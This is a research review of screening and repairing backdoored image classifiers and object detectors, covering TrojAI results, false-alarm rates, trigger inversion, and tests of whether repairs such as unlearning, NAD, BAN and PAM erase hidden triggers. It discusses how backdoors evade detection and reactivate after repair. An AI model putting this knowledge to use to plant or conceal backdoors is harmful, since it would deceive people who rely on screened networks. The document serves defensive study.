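The developers tested ODSCAN on 594 object detectors from two TrojAI rounds, 304 of them clean and 290 backdoored, with four architectures and six kinds of backdoor. Its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification. Guessing would give about 50%, since the two groups were almost equal in size, so the adapted methods were of little use. However, the search as Reese and colleagues describe it looks for a change from one class to another, and an average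 over six kinds of backdoor does not measure how well it finds disappearance attacks.

### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI is the largest blind test of screening so far. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced the programme in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. The evaluators trained 19,264 networks in total, about half of them with backdoors. The networks in the detection rounds included about 6,500 image classifiers and 918 object detectors, and the rest handled text, games and computer security.

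In each round, the teams developed their software on a public set of labelled networks. They then sent it to NIST, which ran it offline on networks the teams had never seen, so that nobody could inspect those networks by hand. The usual metric was the AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

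The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier on the weights of networks known to be clean or backdoored. It requires few assumptions about how a network represents a trigger, but it needs reference networks that resemble the suspect one, and Reese and colleagues found that it became less effective as networks grew. Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. The best AUC among the three teams using it was between 0.86 and 0.93 in the five rounds with image classifiers, and 0.96 and 0.93 in the two rounds with object detectors. The less successful teams scored as low as 0.61.

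A screening method with an AUC of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored networks follow two bell curves of equal width, a method with this AUC that finds 90% of the backdoors also flags 21% of the clean networks. The results for object detectors may also overstate how well the methods work. The evaluators built those networks from publicly available pre-trained ones, which tends to help weight analysis, and the first of the two rounds used only two architectures and one dataset.

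### Attacks the method has not seen

The hidden networks in a TrojAI round came from the same production process as the public ones. Good results on them show that a method had not merely memorised its examples, but not that it can detect new kinds of backdoor. Reese and colleagues came closer to testing this by running software from each of image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from the other two.

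One leading team's round 2 software did well on that round, carried over slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. None of the round 3 submissions carried over well to round 4. The leading team's round 4 software did well on round 2 and fairly well on round 3, which Reese and colleagues count as progress towards general methods. But the team had already worked on the networks from those earlier rounds, so only tests on later rounds show how a method handles unfamiliar networks, and the methods mostly failed those tests.

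A separate analysis found that many of the methods were robust to changes in architecture and dataset but extremely sensitive to the length and speed of training, the network's accuracy, and the nature of the trigger. An investigator usually knows none of these about a network from an unknown source.

Studies outside the programme found similar limits. For their 2025 review of defences, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten networks and screened them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. The methods found successful patch backdoors in different architectures but missed successful ones planted by Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels correct. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18, the architecture researchers most often use to develop them. The test was small and included no clean networks, so it could not measure how often the methods raise false alarms.

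Abad and colleagues found the same omission in most papers on defences, which do not discuss what the defence does to a network without a backdoor. Large benchmarks do not necessarily fill this gap. *BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 11,492 combinations of an attack and a defence, on four architectures and four datasets. These combinations can show how well a defence copes with a backdoor, but they cannot give its false-alarm rate, which has to be measured on networks without a backdoor.

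### How many alarms are false?

The false-alarm rate matters so much because backdoored networks are probably rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 networks on a public site have a backdoor, and that a screening method finds 90% of backdoors and raises false alarms on 10% of clean networks:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

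Only 9 of the 108 flagged networks, or 8.3%, have a backdoor. If half of the 1,000 networks were backdoored, as in the TrojAI tests, the same method would flag 450 backdoored and 50 clean ones, so 90% of the flagged networks would have a backdoor. This share depends on how common backdoors are, and nobody knows how common they are among networks in circulation.

The example is fairly generous to existing methods. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, finding 90% of backdoors with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965, slightly above the best TrojAI result for images. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD with suppression found 92% of the patch backdoors with a lower false-alarm rate of 4%. In the example, it would flag about 9 backdoored and 40 clean networks, so 19% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 90% detection,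 the false-alarm rate would need to be about 0.9%.

If a second method with the same error rates tested the 108 flagged networks, it would flag about 8 of the backdoored ones and 10 of the clean ones, raising the share of correct alarms to 45%. This assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently. However, a second method may well repeat the first one's errors, since some clean networks in TrojAI were misjudged by at least half of the teams.

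An investigator could also look at the reconstructed pattern. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition entry that did this for a ResNet-50 with planted triggers and achieved the second-highest average in the competition. Software reconstructed each trigger and used an image generator to make it more recognisable, and 100 people then tried to identify it from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%; 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% a texture of elephant skin. If adding a recognisable clownfish to any picture made the network classify it as an albatross, that would be good evidence of tampering. An unrecognisable pattern could be a badly reconstructed trigger or no trigger at all.

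### What a pass is worth

In the table above, 1 of the 892 networks that passed has a backdoor, so a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.11%. But this figure is for a detection rate of 90%, and the rate varies by attack. Based on the CIFAR-10 results for MM-BD with suppression, a pass lowers the probability of a patch backdoor from 1% to 0.08%, but the probability of a Bpp backdoor only to 0.67%. If a backdoor is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, a method flags backdoored and clean networks equally often, and a pass leaves the probability at 1%.

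A pass is therefore evidence only against backdoors of the kinds, strengths and poisoning fractions that researchers have tested the method on. It is weakest as evidence when the attacker knows the method and controls the training. Reese and colleagues report that such an attacker can evade searches of this type, but Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of defence papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence.

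A search that finds no trigger is also weaker evidence that the network has no backdoor than an exhaustive search would be. Each method starts from a limited number of points and improves the pattern step by step, so it can stop at a poor pattern and miss a better one. This causes some of the differences between repeated runs on the same network.

### A blind test that would measure trust

TrojAI had hidden networks and independent evaluators, but a test would need several other features for users to know how far to trust a passing result.

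The people who build the networks should include kinds of backdoor that appear in no public training set and reveal them only after the results are in. Some builders should know the screening methods and try to hide their backdoors from them. The test can include even backdoors that no inspector can find, because the builders hold the trigger and can prove afterwards that it works. It should also include backdoors with attack success rates of 20% or 50%, since a test with only strong ones will overstate detection rates.

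The clean networks should be chosen just as carefully. They should include some trained on data with known shortcuts, some on data with very unequal class sizes and some with adversarial training, since each of these might cause false alarms. Many clean networks are needed to show that false alarms are rare. If a method flags none of 300, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but ten networks would be far too few to show this. For each kind of attack, 50 backdoored networks would give a rough detection rate. If a method found 45 of them, its true rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%.

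The teams should receive only the weights and a few clean images, and should fix their thresholds in advance without knowing how many of the networks are backdoored. For object detectors, the evaluators should score misclassification and disappearance attacks separately. They should publish the detection rate for each attack next to the false-alarm rate for each kind of clean network. Users can then combine these rates with their own estimate of how common backdoors are to work out how likely their network is to be backdoored after an alarm or a pass.

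## Does suppressing the trigger remove what encodes it?

A user whose network fails a screening test can discard the network or try to repair it. Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate of the original trigger, which should drop to the level of a network without a backdoor, and by clean accuracy, which should hardly change. But a repair can meet both criteria in different ways.

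In network A, the small network from earlier, the sticker adds 2 to a third feature that clean signs lack, and the weights for "speed limit" are (0, 1, 2). A repair could remove the last of these weights, stop the sticker from producing the third feature, or do both. The table gives the "stop" and "speed limit" scores of a stop sign that carries either the sticker or some other pattern that still produces the third feature:

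| Repair of network A | Features with sticker | Scores with sticker | Scores with other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Output weight removed | (3, 1, 2) | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Sticker no longer produces the feature | (3, 1, 0) | 3 / 1 | 3 / 5 |
| Both | (3, 1, 0) | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

The sticker stops working in all three repaired networks. If the repair only removes the weight, the network still encodes the sticker, but that encoding no longer reaches the output. If the repair only changes what the sticker produces, the third feature still leads to "speed limit", and a different pattern could activate it.

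### What each repair should change

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images. In network A this should have no effect on the backdoor. The third feature is zero on clean signs, so its output weight receives no gradient. Filters that respond only to the sticker also output zero on these images, and a ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back to them. Clean fine-tuning should therefore work better on triggers that share features with ordinary images. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) relies on this argument when it uses clean fine-tuning against triggers that cover the whole image and unlearning against compact ones.

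Unlearning adds a recovered trigger to clean images and trains the network to give their correct labels. The trigger's features are active during this training, so both the output weight and the filters can change. Either change is enough to stop the trigger from working, and once one has happened, there is little pressure for the other. In *LoRA as Oracle*, unlearning worked only when it targeted the true target class, and unlearning a pattern reconstructed for another class left the attack intact. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied unlearning to a version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. This cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

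Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A new student trained on a backdoored teacher's answers to clean images usually does not learn to respond to an artificial trigger. However, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* that backdoors tied to patterns common in clean images can survive.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored network as a student, bringing its attention maps closer to those of a clean teacher. These maps summarise where a layer responds most strongly. A perfectly separate trigger feature is inactive on clean images and adds nothing to the maps, so NAD's training objective does no more than fine-tuning's to change it.

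BAN, a method from 2024, fine-tunes the network while adding noise to its neurons that causes errors. Noise in network A's third feature would raise the "speed limit" score of a clean stop sign, and training against this error would shrink the weight from that feature to the "speed limit" output. BAN can therefore change weights that training on clean images without noise would leave unchanged.

### Results with the original trigger

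The comparisons by Iwahana and colleagues partly fit these predictions. They tested FT-SAM, among other methods, which is a form of clean fine-tuning that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. On German traffic signs, the patch trigger still worked 100% of the time after FT-SAM, while the warping trigger fell to 0.01% and Lira's faint learned pattern to zero. But a pattern blended over the whole image still worked 60.8% of the time, and on CIFAR-10 the patch fell to 2.8%. How much of the image a trigger covers is therefore a poor predictor of whether clean fine-tuning will remove it.

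The same repair can also give opposite results in different studies. FST, which resets the last layer before fine-tuning, left the patch trigger's success rate at 100% in Iwahana and colleagues' tests. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, got a rate of 0.07% with the same architecture, dataset and poisoning fraction. In their 2025 review, Abad, Krček and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that how well defences worked varied substantially with the test set-up.

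### Searching for other patterns

A low success rate for the original trigger does not distinguish between the repairs of network A. Abad, Franch and colleagues therefore probed repaired networks with a search for small changes to an image that both produce the target class and move the features along the trigger direction, the average shift that the trigger causes. They call the patterns it finds "alternative triggers". For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the success rates in per cent were:

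| Backdoor | After BAN: original trigger / probe | After NAD: original trigger / probe |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 11.7 / 80.9 | 8.9 / 63.4 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 / 87.5 | 7.9 / 79.1 |
| Warping | 8.6 / 82.0 | 10.4 / 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 / 74.2 | 10.4 / 85.0 |

The original triggers also had a success rate of about 10% on clean networks, presumably because the test images included the target class. After repair, only the input-aware trigger with BAN clearly exceeded that rate. Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that the repairs suppress the trigger but leave a "backdoor region" in feature space that other patterns can reach. In network A, this would be like changing what the sticker produces while keeping the output weight.

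The conclusion does not follow from these figures, because a search of this kind can also make clean networks give a chosen wrong answer. Attributing its success to the backdoor would require running the same search on clean networks, both with and without the same repair. Abad, Franch and colleagues report neither control in the paper or its appendices. They tested clean networks only with the original trigger patterns.

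Several of Abad, Franch and colleagues' results suggest that the control matters. On the four backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, before any repair, a search that ignored the trigger direction succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of images. In each network, it succeeded at least as often as the guided probe with the same limit on the size of the change, although the guided probe moved the features further along the trigger direction. They infer that the backdoor region is large enough for both searches to reach it, but the result would also make sense if success had little to do with that direction. In one passage they define the region as all feature vectors that the output layer assigns to the target class, but by that definition every clean network also has such a region for every class.

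The patterns also differ from an ordinary planted trigger because the search makes a new one for each image. Abad, Franch and colleagues tried to make backdoored networks unlearn these patterns by training on them with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the patterns for the patch, blended and warping backdoors still worked 96% to 99% of the time afterwards. Unlearning the planted triggers themselves had reduced the success rates of these three backdoors to near chance. If the patterns worked through the same route in the network as the planted trigger, training on them should have at least partly blocked it.

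### A comparison with clean networks

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran one of the missing controls for a related probe, which looks for a small change to the original trigger that makes it work again. Averaged over attacks and repairs, the success rates in per cent were:

| Architecture and dataset | Clean networks | Repaired networks |
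|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the probe succeeded 85% of the time on networks that never had a backdoor. The 63% to 87% that Abad, Franch and colleagues report is therefore unremarkable without a baseline. However, the two probes and sets of networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

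The repaired networks were still easier to fool than clean ones in all four cases, by 9 to 31 points. A remnant of the backdoor could explain the difference. But fine-tuning on a small set of images might itself make a network easier to fool, and Zhu and colleagues did not test this by applying the same repair to clean networks.

They also looked inside the networks. They selected the channels that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network and measured how similarly the same channels behave on triggered images after repair. If $S_l$ is the similarity to the backdoored network at layer $l$, the "backdoor existence coefficient" is

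$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(\text{repaired})-S_l(\text{clean})}{1-S_l(\text{clean})}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. It stayed high after FST, although the original trigger seldom worked. Zhu and colleagues suggest that resetting the last layer cut off the backdoor's effect on the output, like removing only the output weight in network A. The coefficient was lower after FT-SAM and two methods that resemble adversarial training.

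This is better evidence of a surviving encoding than the success of a search, but the repaired network is fine-tuned from the backdoored one, while the clean network is trained separately. Channel 17 may respond to quite different things in two separately trained networks, but fine-tuning will often leave its role much the same. Part of a high coefficient may therefore reflect this shared origin rather than the trigger. Channels that do not respond to the trigger could serve as a comparison.

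### How quickly the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues tested whether a repaired network relearns the backdoor faster than a clean network learns it. They trained each network briefly on clean images and a few triggered ones with the target label. Before this, the original triggers worked at most 5.8% of the time in every repaired network. Afterwards, the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

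| Network | Small patch | Blended pattern | Image-specific pattern | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| FT-SAM | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| Unlearning, reconstructed trigger | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
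| Unlearning, exact trigger | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

This is strong evidence that five of the repairs left something behind. The few triggered images were not enough to implant a backdoor from scratch in the clean network. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the fast recovery either, because unlearning with the exact trigger also fine-tunes the network, yet relearning stayed slow.

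The test measures learning speed and works only within a narrow range. Min and colleagues used very few triggered images because somewhat more would have taught the patch backdoor to a clean network too. The test also detects some remnants more easily than others. If a repair has removed only network A's output weight, retraining needs to restore just that weight. If the sticker no longer produces the third feature, retraining has to rebuild the filters, which may take longer even though the rest of the route is intact.

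This difference may help explain why the two kinds of test give conflicting results about unlearning. When Min and colleagues unlearned the exact trigger, the backdoor returned no faster than in a clean network. When Abad, Franch and colleagues did much the same, their probe often remained highly effective. Either the network kept a route to the target class that the original trigger no longer uses, or the probe exploited weaknesses that clean networks also have. Only the missing control could show which explanation is right.

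### Repairs that hold

Min and colleagues also examined networks whose weights lie between those of the backdoored network, $W_0$, and the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

For most repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% for some mixtures with $t$ below 0.5. With exact unlearning, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The other repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the repaired weights are still close to weights that encode the backdoor.

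PAM is designed to prevent this. It reconstructs a trigger, moves the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored network, calculates the correction needed there, and applies that correction to the repaired network. PAM passed the relearning test, even though its reconstructed triggers came from the same method whose unlearning failed that test. On CIFAR-10, it reduced average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%.

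PAM does not work against every attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested it on a vision transformer. It worked against the patch, warping and input-aware backdoors but not reliably against three others, which the paper describes as having low orthogonality or low linearity. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average attack success rate of 12.5% after a reactivation test, compared with 10.0% for an idealised form of unlearning. The other methods compared, apart from PAM, failed.

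Removing directions from the weights may also last longer than pruning channels. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired models on increasing numbers of poisoned examples. After Fine-Pruning or Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's method had removed the suspect directions. This supports removing directions, but the comparison included no model that had never been backdoored, so it is unclear whether models repaired this way still relearn the backdoor faster than a clean model would learn it. The result also may not hold for convolutional networks, because the tested models combine a language model with an image encoder.

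### Object detectors after fine-tuning

The only tests on object detectors use the original trigger. Dunnett and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning and FT-SAM to their backdoored networks, using 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images (about 2% and 4% of the clean training data), with ten random selections of each size. In most cases, the disappearance version of BadDet+ still made the network miss more than 40% of triggered signs, compared with 84% to 98% before fine-tuning.

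In misclassification attacks, the older BadDet generally survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS. This seems to conflict with the claim that BadDet+ acts in its own trigger subspace, since clean images should have little effect on such a subspace. However, the two attacks started with different success rates and true detection rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The test was also mild. Iwahana and colleagues gave their classifier repairs a similar share of the training data, 5%, but on CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images. Dunnett and colleagues left out pruning, adversarial fine-tuning and methods that screen inputs while the network is in use. They explain that existing pruning methods are designed for convolutional classifiers and that adapting them to transformers would take considerable work. They did try compressing the test images, but no level of compression substantially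 weakened the attack without a large loss of mAP. Compressing the images leaves the network unchanged, so it could not have removed the encoding.

### Telling erasure from disconnection

Repair can remove the trigger's encoding without removing all information about the trigger, because even a clean network's early layers respond to a visible white square. The encoding is gone if the repaired network represents the trigger no more strongly, and links it to the target class no more closely, than a clean network given the same repair.

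Researchers could test the two halves of the route separately. To test the features, they could retrain only the output layer on a few triggered images. In network A, the backdoor would return if the repair had removed only the output weight. It could not return if the sticker no longer produced the third feature, because a stop sign would then have the same features with or without the sticker.

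To test whether the repaired output layer still links the trigger to the target class, researchers could add the trigger's average feature shift, measured before the repair, to the features of clean images. If the network then predicts the target class, the link has survived. Abad, Franch and colleagues ran this test on a backdoored network but report no result for a repaired one. They suggest that the repaired output weights still have a large component along the trigger direction, which they could have measured directly. Fine-tuning can change what each feature means, so researchers should first use clean images to check that the features before and after repair still correspond.

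To be useful, the search for other patterns should compare repaired backdoored networks with repaired clean ones under the same limits, and the target class with every other class. If the target class is no easier to reach than the other nine in CIFAR-10, or is equally easy to reach in the repaired clean networks, the search has found no trace of the backdoor. If it is easier to reach only in the networks that once had the backdoor, and adding the old shift still produces the target class, the repair has not removed the route from that shift to the target class.
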